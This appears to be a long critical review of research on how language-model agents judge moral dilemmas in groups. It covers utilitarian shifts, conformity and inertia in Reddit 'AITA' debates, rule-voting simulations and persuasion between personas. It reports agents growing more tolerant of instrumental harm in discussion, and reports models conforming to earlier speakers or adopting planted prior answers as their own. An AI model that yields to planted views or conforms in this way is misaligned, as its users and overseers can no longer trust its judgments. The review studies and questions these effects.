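Utilitarianism contains at least two ideas that a person can hold separately, and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, has a separate score for each. Impartial beneficence is the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, so you may have to make a large sacrifice to save a stranger's life. Instrumental harm is the view that causing harm can be right when it serves a greater good. A person who gives most of their income to distant strangers but would never push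 someone off a bridge to save others scores high on the first and low on the second.

Someone who wants to know whether the shift is dangerous should care which of the two changed. Groups that had become more impartial would be easier to defend than groups that had become more comfortable with killing. The agents discussed how far they agreed with the scale's general statements and then rated their agreement. These are the estimated differences between groups and solo agents:

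| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 (not significant) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 (not significant) | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.43 (not significant) |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

Keshmirian and colleagues write that, with all models pooled, groups scored significantly higher than solo agents on impartial beneficence. Elsewhere in their main analysis, a positive estimate means that groups gave higher ratings. If that also holds here, the table contradicts their claim, since five of the six estimates are negative and no significant estimate is positive.

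The sentence about impartiality fits the table and the other results only if the signs are reversed in the impartiality column alone, so that a negative number there means groups scored higher. The table does not indicate such a reversal. If the signs were reversed throughout, the instrumental harm scores would mean that five models became less willing to accept harm as a means. That is hard to reconcile with the personal dilemmas, where all six became more willing.

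The signs are unreliable elsewhere in the paper. For one type of case in the CNI questionnaire (discussed below), the researchers describe both a pooled estimate of +0.33 and QwQ's estimate of −0.36 as utilitarian boosts. On the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues call GPT-4.1 more "beneficence-oriented" in groups, which is true only if its −1.15 means an increase.

The discrepancy therefore remains, though the code is public and rerunning one regression should settle it. If the labels are right, discussion made most models more tolerant of harm and three of them less impartial. This reading fits the dilemma results best and is the more worrying one. If the researchers' sentence is right, Llama 3.3 alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the six estimates' total, and only three models show a significant rise. Either way, greater impartiality is not a mechanism that all six models share, although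 the published abstract gives "enhanced impartiality" as one example of what changed in groups.

Tested alone in *Do no harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Llama 3.3 strongly resisted suggestions of causing harm even when the benefits were greater, but its answers shifted when the experimenters rewrote the dilemmas around inaction. In groups, it seemed largely indifferent to whether harm came from acting or failing to act. The prompts were different, so this is only weak evidence that discussion weakens a restraint the model shows alone. If it does, a safety test on single agents would miss the change.

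### What the CNI cases can identify

The researchers also gave the agents the CNI questionnaire, which has four versions of each dilemma. With all six models pooled, groups differed from solo agents in only one version, the one where acting does the most good and also respects the norm (estimate = 0.33, p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that discussion made agents more sensitive to outcomes without changing their respect for norms or their preference for inaction, and that this matches the pattern in human groups.

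That inference is weak because, where the norm and the outcome both favour acting, a group will endorse acting more if it cares more about outcomes, cares more about the norm, or is simply readier to act. In the previous section's worked example, raising the consequence parameter from 0.3 to 0.4 changed the chance of endorsing an act by only 2.5 percentage points in this version, but by 7.5 points in each version where the norm and the outcome conflict. So if agents had become more sensitive to outcomes, the largest changes should have appeared in the conflict cases, where the pooled data show nothing significant. The result (p = 0.045) would also probably lose significance after a correction for ratings that come from the same conversation.

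The researchers put more weight on the differences between models, and gave three of them descriptive names. They called QwQ "the utility maximizer" because it favoured the best outcome whether the harm came from action or inaction, and whether or not that outcome required breaking a norm. They called GPT-4.1 "the exception handler". It became more utilitarian only where breaking a norm gave the best result, which suggests that it generally follows rules but will override them when enough is at stake. This shift was barely significant (p = 0.049).

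The researchers call Llama 3.3 "the outcome optimizer". It shifted most in the two versions where a norm forbids the act, whether the act would do good or harm. They add that Llama groups also became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes, and attribute this to the version in which acting is best and the norm supports it. This conflicts with the model's label and with their own definition, by which acting in that version gives the best outcome. They may have meant the opposite choice, but the description cannot be right as written.

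Keshmirian and colleagues revise several of these profiles on the poster. They describe GPT-4.1 as an impartial utilitarian, Qwen3 and QwQ as utilitarians that favour action, and Qwen2.5 as largely unaffected outside personal dilemmas. They call Gemma 3 a "norm-aligned optimizer" that is utilitarian only when acts stay within moral norms. But Gemma 3 had the largest utilitarian boost on personal dilemmas, in which the character typically kills someone. The profile may be accurate for the CNI cases, but it cannot describe the model in general.

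These changes suggest that the profiles are sensitive to the analysis. The claim that the models differ seems well supported, since the raw estimates vary so widely. It is much less certain how each model differs, and I would not base a safety measure for one model on its profile.

### What the solo agents did not get

A solo agent wrote one message. An agent in a pair wrote seven, and it gave its private rating after a transcript of twelve messages, each ending in a score. In a triad, the transcript was eighteen messages long. Compared with solo agents, agents in groups wrote more, interacted with other agents, saw earlier scores, were instructed to reach consensus, and were invited to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Any of these differences could have raised the ratings.

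Keshmirian and colleagues tested whether extra writing alone could explain the shift by running a self-debate, in which one model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. A third-party summary reports that this produced no significant boost in utilitarian verdicts. If so, long reflection alone is not enough, and something about having a partner matters, even when the partner is a copy. Without the numbers, it is unclear whether the effect was close to zero or the estimate was too noisy to tell.

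Self-debate does not test the effect of the consensus instruction. In principle, an instruction to agree should bring ratings closer together without raising them. If one agent opens at 2 and the other at 4, they can meet at 3, and the average stays the same. The average rises only if the stricter agent moves further than the lenient one, possibly because mitigating circumstances are easy to add, as the agents did with coercion and then "moral resilience", whereas "you may not hand over a child to be killed" leaves little to add. An agent that must write a detailed message in every round would therefore have more to write on the lenient side.

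The language of the discussions gives some support to a less flattering explanation, that the model writes more warmly when it answers another agent and this warmth carries over into its judgment of the act. An automatic classifier labelled 39 per cent of solo arguments as mainly expressing disgust, against 19 per cent of group arguments, which were more often neutral. A second classifier found approval in 12 per cent of solo arguments and 33 per cent of group ones. The researchers think the move away from negative emotion reflects the utilitarian shift. But most messages in the sample transcript open by appreciating what the other agent wrote, so a classifier could easily record politeness as approval.

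The researchers also measured features of language that earlier work had linked to receptiveness to other views, such as hedging. They expected more of these in discussions than in solo reflections but found fewer. Words that signal reasoning were also rarer in discussions. This is evidence against the view that groups became more utilitarian by reasoning better, though word counts are a crude measure of reasoning.

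Keshmirian and colleagues also tested whether like-minded agents polarize as people do. They instructed some agents to reason deontologically and others to reason in a utilitarian way. Ratings from pairs of deontological agents rose by 0.377 from the first round to the joint verdict, whereas polarization would have made their verdicts stricter. Ratings from mixed pairs fell by 0.323, which suggests that the deontological agent influenced the joint verdict more than the utilitarian one did.

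The deontological pairs might have softened because the effect of an assigned outlook fades. A model told to be strict starts below its usual rating, and its ratings may return to normal as the conversation grows and the instruction makes up less of the prompt. Ratings would then rise even if discussion did not push the agents toward utilitarian verdicts. Testing pairs of utilitarian agents would help, since their ratings should fall if assigned outlooks fade, but the poster has no figure for such pairs.

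Pairs of copies of one model shifted toward utilitarian verdicts by 0.29, while pairs of different models shifted away from them by 0.30. This suggests that the shift toward utilitarian verdicts depends partly on which models are in the group, not on discussion alone.

Four further controls would be cheap to run:

- Let the agents discuss the case without asking them to reach a consensus.
- Hide the numerical scores during the discussion, so that agents can respond only to reasons.
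- Give a finished transcript to a fresh solo agent and ask for its rating, which would separate reading the arguments from taking part.
- Ask half the groups how acceptable it would have been to refuse. If ratings rise for refusing as well, the agents have become more permissive about both options, as Germar's human groups did, and not more utilitarian.

The last of these seems the most important, because in the personal dilemmas the agents rated only the utilitarian option, as did the people in the human study.

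### Whether the result holds for newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication, successful or failed, on models released in 2026. The newest of the six models dates from April 2025, and companies have changed how they train models since then. Other researchers already treat the finding as established. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites it, along with work on factual accuracy and division of labour, as an example of how groups of agents behave differently from single ones, but does not test it again.

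I expect some shift on personal dilemmas to replicate, since it appeared in models from four companies and is large enough to survive a stricter analysis. I don't expect its size or its direction on other dilemmas to carry over, because they varied so much among models released within about eight months of one another. Five of the six models are free to download, so another team could repeat the original experiment exactly and add the missing controls before trying a newer model.

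## Different models in discussion: everyday dilemmas, speaking order and who gives way

Most of Keshmirian and colleagues' groups consisted of copies of one model, so it hardly mattered which agent gave way. When the models differ, the group's verdict can depend on which one yields more easily. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested this on disputed Reddit posts with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They released a first version of the study in October 2025 and have since expanded it to more than 30,000 debates.

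They varied both the models and the protocol. Zargari Marandi (2026) points out in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* that researchers usually change only the models, which makes it hard to tell whether the models or the protocol produced a result.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected up to 100 comments on each post and recorded the label each comment gave. They ranked the posts by how much commenters disagreed, measured as the entropy of the labels, which is zero when every comment gives the same label and highest when all five labels are equally common. The agents did not see the comments or the updates that writers often add to their posts after people reply.

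### Which model changes its verdict

Under the synchronous protocol, each pair of models judged all 1,000 posts, ending the discussion of each post as soon as they agreed. All figures in this table are percentages of the posts.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT-4.1 3.1 |
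| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | GPT-4.1 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

(The first three figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103, so one of them must be a misprint.)

Some of the agreement in round 1 would be expected by chance, because all three models choose the same label most often. When paired with Claude, GPT-4.1 cleared the writer and blamed the other party in about 79 per cent of its first verdicts, and Claude did so in about 56 per cent. If each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 47 per cent of the posts. The same calculation gives 45 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, only about eight points below their actual agreement.

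The revision rates understate how one-sided the debates were, because an agent could change its verdict only if the pair had disagreed in round 1. Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 339 posts, and Claude changed its verdict on 83 per cent of those, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4.1. In 464 disagreements with Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict six times, while Gemini changed its verdict in 89 per cent of them.

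The final verdicts in debates with GPT-4.1 therefore looked much like GPT-4.1's opening verdicts. Claude's most common change was from blaming both parties to blaming only the other one. Gemini had blamed the writer about a third of the time, and its most common change was from blaming the writer to clearing them. Someone who asked such a group about their own quarrel would mostly get GPT-4.1's lenient answer, endorsed by a second model.

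The models sometimes gave a different verdict in a debate than they gave alone, even before reading another agent's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each model alone three times on every post. GPT-4.1's opening verdict in a debate matched its solo verdict about 86 per cent of the time, Claude's about 75 per cent and Gemini's only 54 per cent. Alone, Gemini cleared the writer on 27 per cent of posts and blamed both parties on about 25 per cent. In the first round of a debate, it cleared the writer on about 51 per cent and blamed both parties on about 7 per cent. The prospect of a debate may not be the whole cause, because the solo prompt also differed in smaller ways, such as asking for one paragraph of explanation instead of two. Even so, a model's private first verdict in a debate is a poor guide to what it would have answered alone.

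### What happens when agents answer in turn

GPT-4.1 seems to rarely change its verdict under the synchronous protocol. Under the round-robin protocol, however, with Claude answering first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in round 1. The two had agreed on only 66 per cent of posts when neither could see the other's answer. Reading Claude's verdict first seems to have led GPT-4.1 to agree on roughly 70 per cent of the posts where the two would otherwise have disagreed.

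When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude second, only about 40 per cent of debates ended in agreement in round 1. The two models agreed 66 per cent of the time when neither saw the other's answer, so seeing GPT-4.1's verdict apparently made Claude more likely to give a different one. Gemini behaved like GPT-4.1 and went along with whichever model spoke before it in about 90 per cent of debates.

With all three models in the discussion, nearly every debate ended in consensus. One of the published transcripts concerns a British man whose girlfriend says that his refusal to go to Disneyland in Florida is a dealbreaker. He would rather save the money for a house. Gemini goes first and gives the verdict that he is not to blame. Claude's verdict is that neither person is to blame, and GPT-4.1 agrees with Claude. Gemini repeats its verdict in round 2, then switches in round 3 to blaming both, which neither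 of the other models had proposed. In round 4 it writes that it is "reverting" to the view that neither is to blame, although it had never held that view. Claude and GPT-4.1 keep the label that neither is to blame in every round.

Gemini's explanation in round 3, that the man could have looked harder for a compromise, is reasonable. Gemini dropped it after the other two models answered it. But the last message reads more like an attempt to find the label that would end the discussion than a considered return to an earlier position.

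### Measuring inertia and conformity separately

To put the two protocols on one scale, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a single statistical model to all the debates. It gives each of the five labels a score, and the label with the higher score is more likely to be the agent's next verdict. For model m, judging dilemma d in round r, the score of label v is

score(v) = θ(m,v) + φ(d,v) + α(m) · same(v) + γ_prev(m) · n_prev(v) + γ_within(m) · n_within(v).

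The chance of verdict v is then e^score(v) divided by the sum of e^score over all five labels. The terms work as follows.

- θ is the model's general liking for a label, such as GPT-4.1's for clearing the writer.
- φ is how far the dilemma itself favours a label, whichever model is judging.
- α is inertia. It counts only for the label the agent gave in the previous round, because same(v) is 1 for that label and 0 for the rest.
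- γ_prev is conformity to earlier rounds, multiplied by how often the label came up in them.
- γ_within is conformity within the round, multiplied by how many agents have already given the label in the current round. Under the synchronous protocol that number is always zero.

The table gives each estimate as an odds ratio (e raised to the power of the estimate).

| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
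|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | about 1.3 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | about 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | about 1.0 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would blame both parties in a quarrel 30 per cent of the time, which is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. If one earlier speaker in the round has blamed both, the odds rise by a factor of 9.20 to about 3.9, a probability of about 80 per cent. From the same 30 per cent, one such speaker would raise Gemini to 69 per cent and Claude to 31.

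This also explains how GPT-4.1 can be both the most stubborn and the most pliable of the three models. Inertia applies only once a model has given a verdict. In the first round of a round-robin debate, the second speaker has not yet given one, so inertia does not offset conformity within the round. Under the synchronous protocol, GPT-4.1 has already given a verdict by the time it reads another answer, and its inertia of 8.31 is opposed only by the weak pull of earlier rounds. In the second round of a round-robin debate, conformity within the round (9.20) and inertia (8.31) are both present and nearly cancel.

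The effect grows with each speaker. Suppose Claude goes first and blames both parties, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini would each have done so 30 per cent of the time on their own. If they judged independently, both would agree with Claude on 9 per cent of such posts. When they speak in turn, GPT-4.1 has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with Claude. If it does, Gemini sees the same label twice and has a 92 per cent chance of agreeing too, so the group is unanimous after one round about 73 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the result would take it for strong agreement among three companies' models.

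*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) offers a general theory of such cascades, drawing on physicists' models of social behavior. It predicts that a group adopts a shared bias once conformity passes a critical threshold, which depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness in their answers. GPT-4.1's preference for clearing the writer is one such initial bias. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70 per cent of the three-way debates ended with the writer cleared, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

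The estimates are best treated as approximate. The first version of the paper put GPT-4.1's conformity within the round at 8.68, and a variant that allows the tendency toward some labels to differ between debates gives about 6.2. With the 6.2 figure, the 30 per cent in the example rises to 73 per cent instead of 80. The three models rank in the same order in each case.

A more serious problem is that the equation gives other agents' verdicts the same pull on an agent whatever that agent said before. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also fitted a version without this assumption, and it described the data better. In that version, another speaker's verdict makes Claude slightly less likely to give the same one (an odds ratio of 0.82), unless Claude gave that verdict in the previous round, in which case the ratio is about 12. The 1.03 in the table is therefore an average of two quite different reactions.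 Claude mostly disregards a verdict that differs from its own, and holds firmly to its own when the other agent agrees with it.

The equation also does not include who gave an earlier verdict. In three-way debates, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude, so either the identity of the previous speaker or its place just before GPT-4.1 seems to matter. The equation cannot separate conformity from persuasion either, because every verdict came with an explanation.

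### Do the agents come to share values?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied which values the agents appealed to as well as whom they blamed. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each explanation and pick up to five values from a list of 48, shortened from a catalogue of values expressed in real conversations with Claude. GPT-4.1 more often cited personal autonomy, honest communication, and consent and personal boundaries. Claude more often cited constructive dialogue, reconciliation and the handling of emotions, and Gemini also leaned toward empathy.

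The researchers measured how alike two explanations were with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of values that both cite by the number that at least one cites. Two lists of five values score 2/8, or 0.25, if they share two values and 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three.

Among pairs that started out disagreeing and later agreed, the score rose from 0.345 to 0.453 for Claude and GPT-4.1, from 0.268 to 0.431 for Claude and Gemini, and from 0.274 to 0.418 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. For the last two pairs, this amounts to sharing three values instead of two. The score hardly changed for pairs that never agreed, rising from 0.286 to 0.304 for Claude and GPT-4.1, for example. Agents that changed their verdict often adopted a value that the other agent had cited and they had not. Claude and Gemini tended to adopt GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty. On the rare occasions when GPT-4.1 changed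 its verdict, it mostly adopted empathy and understanding from Claude.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat these inherited values as a proxy for how persuasive each value is. But the values may simply follow from the label an agent switches to, because a label limits the reasons one can sensibly give for it. An agent that has switched to clearing the writer in a quarrel about an uninvited guest will almost have to mention boundaries, whatever made it switch.

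The scores fit this explanation well. Claude and Gemini scored 0.443 averaged over every round in which they agreed, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini scored 0.420. Most of these were first rounds, with no discussion beforehand. When the agents agreed only after arguing, the scores were 0.431 and 0.418. Discussion brought them about as close as they would have been if they had agreed from the start.

Inconsistent classification also limits how high the scores can go. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same explanations a second time, its two lists scored only 0.64 against each other. One of the two researchers coded a sample of 100 explanations, and those lists scored 0.53 against the model's. The rise from disagreement to agreement is probably real, since it also appeared when GPT-5 did the classifying, but small differences between particular values deserve little weight.

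### Changing the instructions and the models

In a "balanced" version of the prompt, consensus counted as much as the correct verdict, and agents could switch for the sake of agreement unless the new verdict seemed blatantly wrong. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini, which works out at roughly 15 and 11 per cent of posts. It remained the least flexible of the three. The researchers also tried an adversarial version of the prompt. These are the percentages of posts on which a pair never agreed:

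| Pair | Original prompt | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4 | 7.3 | 23.9 |

An earlier workshop version of the study, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, concludes that prompts made agents more flexible but often led them to diverge. The table supports the claim about divergence only for Claude and Gemini, whose failures to agree rose by 14 posts in 1,000, a small enough rise to be chance. The two pairs that included GPT-4.1 agreed more often, and failures to agree between GPT-4.1 and Gemini fell by more than half.

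Two flexible agents can still fail to agree under the synchronous protocol, however, because both revise at the same moment. If one blames both parties, the other blames neither, and each adopts the other's verdict, they still disagree. Claude and Gemini both changed their verdicts readily, so the balanced prompt could easily have produced more of these swaps between them. A single stubborn agent prevents swaps, which may be why the balanced prompt worked better in the pairs with GPT-4.1.

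Instructions also changed which values the agents cited. When told to emphasise empathy and understanding, GPT-4.1 cited that value in 49 per cent of its messages to Claude, up from 26 per cent. Claude's rate rose from 30 to 40 per cent. The paper lists GPT-4.1's change as an increase of 46.7 per cent, but that divides by the new figure instead of the old one, and the correct increase is 88 per cent. Since a sentence in the prompt can nearly double how often a model cites a value, the value profiles above may not hold under different instructions.

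The revised study adds synchronous debates between the three original models and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), and debates under both protocols with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the writer even more than GPT-4.1 did, clearing the writer on about 91 per cent of posts against each opponent. If GPT-4.1 cleared the writer as often as usual, the two must have agreed from the start on at least 70 per cent of posts. A group made up of these two would usually agree, but neither model would often say that the writer was wrong.

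Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once because of cost. With 1,000 posts, an average is unlikely to be off by more than about three percentage points through chance, but a single debate could end differently on a second run. They also call their three main models outdated, since newer ones reason at length before they answer. That reasoning could weaken conformity, if an agent reaches its own verdict before considering the other agent's, or it could help the agent justify agreeing. The estimates for GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini differ too much to be a reliable basis for predicting a new model's, but anyone can test a new model by rerunning the debates in both orders and fitting the same equation.

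### Agents that write their own rules

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents write the options themselves and then vote on them, whereas the Reddit agents chose among five ready-made labels. The simulation is named after Nomic, a 1982 game in which changing the rules is a move. The agents receive a short legal and ethical case about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car, a discriminatory system, or the ownership of an AI-composed symphony. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a legal rule, argues for it, and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning rule earns its author ten points, and a tied or undecided vote earns five points each. Agents can see all earlier proposals, arguments, votes and scores.

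Hota and Jokinen used ten open models in two set-ups. In one, five copies of the same model formed a group, and each model's group went through each of the four cases once. In the other, ten agents, each on a different model, formed a single group, which went through each case six times.

In the mixed group, some models got their rules adopted much more often than others. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Thirty rounds had no winner. Voting for themselves did not help models win. Llama 3 voted for itself most often, in 44 per cent of rounds.

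Most of the other models in the mixed group voted for themselves in 15 to 33 per cent of rounds. In groups made up of copies of one model, Llama 2 agents voted for themselves in 87 per cent of rounds, Qwen3 agents in 74 per cent and Gemma 2 agents in 55 per cent. Agents in these groups were also more likely than those in the mixed group to vote for an agent that had voted for them in the previous round (45 per cent against 16), and less likely to change their vote from one round to the next (43 per cent against 72). Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models discourages agents from voting for themselves and opens up the discussion.

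The mixed groups were also twice as large, which complicates the comparison. An agent that votes at random picks its own proposal one time in five in a group of five and one time in ten in a group of ten. Llama 2 picked its own proposal 87 per cent of the time among copies of itself, and Llama 3 did so 44 per cent of the time in the mixed group. Both rates are a little over four times what random voting would produce. Group size also fully explains the reported difference in how densely votes connect the agents (0.25 against 0.11). Each agent casts one vote, so the density is always one divided by the number of other agents, which is a quarter in a group of five and a ninth in a group of ten.

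The NomicLaw paper also reports that the author of a round-one proposal eventually won in 25 per cent of runs among copies and 12 per cent in the mixed group, and interprets this as a stronger first-mover advantage among copies. Chance alone would give about 20 and 10 per cent. The agents in NomicLaw propose their rules independently, so none of them speaks first in the way that mattered so much in the Reddit debates.

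The scoring also gives agents a reason to vote for their own rules. If every agent does so, the vote is tied and each gets five points. If one agent votes for another's rule instead, the other agent gets ten points and the voter gets nothing. Copies of one model may just be more likely to settle on the same safe strategy, in which case their votes would reflect the scoring more than how openly they deliberate.

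The arguments are the better evidence for mixing models. Hota and Jokinen used two language models to sort the justifications into ten legal themes, and people checked a tenth of the labels. Justice often made up more than 70 per cent of the themes in proposals from copies of one model, compared with roughly 40 to 60 per cent in the mixed group. Harm prevention made up 30 to 40 per cent of the mixed group's reasoning in the self-driving case, but rarely more than 15 per cent of the copies' reasoning in any case. Both groups rarely appealed to overall benefit.

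Group size probably matters less here, since ten copies of a model that always argues from justice would presumably still do so. But each group of copies went through a case only once, so the comparison is descriptive. Hota and Jokinen also did not check whether the proposed rules differed in substance or only in wording, and models that cite different principles can still support nearly the same law.

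## Two models at odds: persuasion, personality and confidence

The agents that judged Reddit posts often agreed from the start. Other researchers put two agents on opposite sides of a moral question and record which one changes its position. Confident moderates had the most influence in some human groups, so one might expect the more confident agent to win. This is hard to test because a confident agent may also be stubborn or have better arguments.

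### Two early experiments

In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), a "base agent" chose between two actions in a scenario, and a "persuader" then tried to talk it into the other one over four turns, in messages of at most 75 words. The 100 scenarios came from an existing collection, and in each a case could be made for either action. The researchers recorded how often the base agent switched. They also estimated the probability that it would choose a given action before and after the conversation, and averaged the size of the change. If the probability of keeping a promise fell from 90 to 40 per cent, for example, the change was 0.5.

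Eight models each played both roles, persuader and base agent. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B switched their choices in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly kept theirs. Models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded, so the outcome depended mainly on the base agent. When Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, the average change was 0.49 in the ambiguous scenarios but only 0.06 in scenarios with a clear answer. Haiku was therefore not agreeing with everything. But the experiment had no control in which the base agent had a neutral conversation of the same length, so some of the switching may come from being asked again.

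Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, used debates to measure how firmly a model holds a choice. They built 472 scenarios in Chinese, such as one in which a divorced mother could get free treatment for her sick child through a sham marriage. A model picked one of two options and rated its firmness from 1 (not very certain) to 3 (extremely certain). An opponent was instructed to defend the other option with full firmness for two rounds. The researchers then asked the first model to step out of the debate and choose again.

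| | ChatGLM2 | Ernie | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices rated 3 | 12 | 3 | 89 | 52 |
| First choices rated 1 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept after the debate, if rated 3 | 53 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Kept after the debate, if rated 1 | 29 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Models seem more likely to keep their choices when they are confident in them. For three of the models, though, the bottom row covers at most two of the 472 scenarios, because the share rounds to zero. Only ChatGLM2 gave enough ratings of 1 for a comparison, and its answers varied even without an opponent. When asked three times, it gave the same answer every time in only 56 per cent of scenarios, which implies that a second answer would match the first about 71 per cent of the time. Some of the changes of answer that look like persuasion are therefore noise.

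The published sample debate also shows that counting labels can mislead. A lawyer has found evidence of a client's guilt and can withhold it (option A) or disclose it (option B). Before the debate, ChatGLM2 chooses A but argues for disclosure. Afterwards, it chooses B but argues for withholding the evidence. The position it argues for does change, but in the opposite direction from its labels.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier and offered only two options, so an agent could either switch answers or keep its own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 78 dilemmas with a seven-point scale. They first recorded the probability a model gave to each point. Then they reminded it of its answer, showed it an argument for a different point and measured the probabilities again.

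The models' average answer closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap when the argument was for a point one or two steps away, but only 7 to 24 per cent when the point was four or more steps away. Wang and Koch describe this as resistance to distant views. But 40 per cent of a two-step gap and 16 per cent of a five-step gap are both 0.8 of a step, so the distant arguments may have moved the models about as far as the near ones. In a two-option experiment, a shift of that size would often leave the choice unchanged and count as no persuasion.

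They also found that an agent can adopt a planted view as its own. When the prompt described a position as GPT-4o's previous answer, GPT-4o came to prefer it to its real answer in 91 per cent of trials, compared with 44 per cent when the prompt attributed the position to the user and 17 per cent when it attributed it to another AI. Huang and colleagues had told their base agents which action the agents had chosen, which may explain part of the resistance they measured. Newer models are much less susceptible to planted answers. GPT-5.4 adopted them in 12 per cent of trials.

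### Debates between personas

In Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, either agent could change its position. The researchers took 131 quarrels about relationships from a collection of posts to "Am I the Asshole", choosing only posts where equal numbers of people had blamed the writer and the other party. Agents rated each quarrel from 1 (the writer is strongly to blame) to 5 (the other party is strongly to blame).

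Each agent had a persona with six features:

- age, from 20 to 60 in steps of ten;
- gender (male, female or non-binary);
- country (China, the United States, Brazil, France, Nigeria or India);
- social class (lower, middle or upper);
- political outlook, which combined economic left or right with a libertarian or authoritarian view of society;
- personality, with one of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) set high or low and the others neutral.

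These combine into 10,800 personas, and the researchers sampled 500 of them. For each quarrel, they drew ten pairs of personas that had given opposing ratings. The two agents took turns for up to five rounds, giving a rating each time, and the debate ended early if they converged. The prompt allowed them to update or keep their rating and stated that "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency".

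Political outlook and personality affected the opening ratings most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the writer least and authoritarian-right personas most. Conscientious personas were harsher than open or agreeable ones, and social class made no significant difference. On GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas leaned toward blaming the writer, while personas on Qwen3 more often blamed the other party.

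### Which personas won

The researchers scored persuasion in three ways. The consensus rate is the share of debates that ended in agreement, and efficiency is the number of turns needed to reach it. The self-alignment rate is the share of those agreements in which an agent ended with the rating it started with.

Suppose one agent never changes its opening rating, and its opponent adopts that rating in four debates out of ten. The agent's consensus rate is 40 per cent and its self-alignment rate is 100 per cent. A second agent always adopts its opponent's rating, so its consensus rate is 100 per cent and its self-alignment rate is zero. The second agent has the higher consensus rate, although it has persuaded nobody. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all debates in which the opponent was persuaded to adopt the agent's opening rating, which is 40 per cent for the first agent and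 zero for the second.

The distinction matters for the results on personality. Open, agreeable and conscientious personas reached agreement more often, while personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion more often ended with the position they started with. Liu, Song and colleagues acknowledge that the personas with higher consensus rates tended to be easier to persuade, but they also credit open personas with greater persuasive success, which is true only if agreeing counts as persuading.

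Libertarian personas reached agreement more often and faster than authoritarian ones. It is less clear which libertarian personas did best, because the researchers give two different answers. In one passage they single out the libertarian right, which reached agreement often and quickly without giving up its opening ratings. In another they call the libertarian left the most effective.

Some of these differences may come directly from the instructions. The description of a highly open person includes the sentence "Your intellect is sharp and your views are liberal", which combines personality with politics. Agents with low openness are told that they lack intellect and dislike being challenged, and those with low agreeableness that they are immoral and selfish, so it is unsurprising that both found it hard to agree with anyone.

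Agents might also drift back toward the rating the model would give without a persona. On GPT-4o, that rating averaged 2.86, higher than for any persona group. The libertarian-left personas, which blamed the writer least, started closest to it, so drift could make them look persuasive. On Llama 4 Maverick, however, the rating without a persona (2.61) was lower than the ratings with personas, so drift should favour the harsher, authoritarian side. The researchers report broadly similar results for both models, which counts against drift as the main explanation.

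Reversing which persona spoke first did not significantly change how often agents agreed (p = 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for Llama 4 Maverick). Both agents had already committed to a rating, unlike the second speaker in a round-robin debate about a Reddit post.

### Why agents grow surer while their appeals weaken

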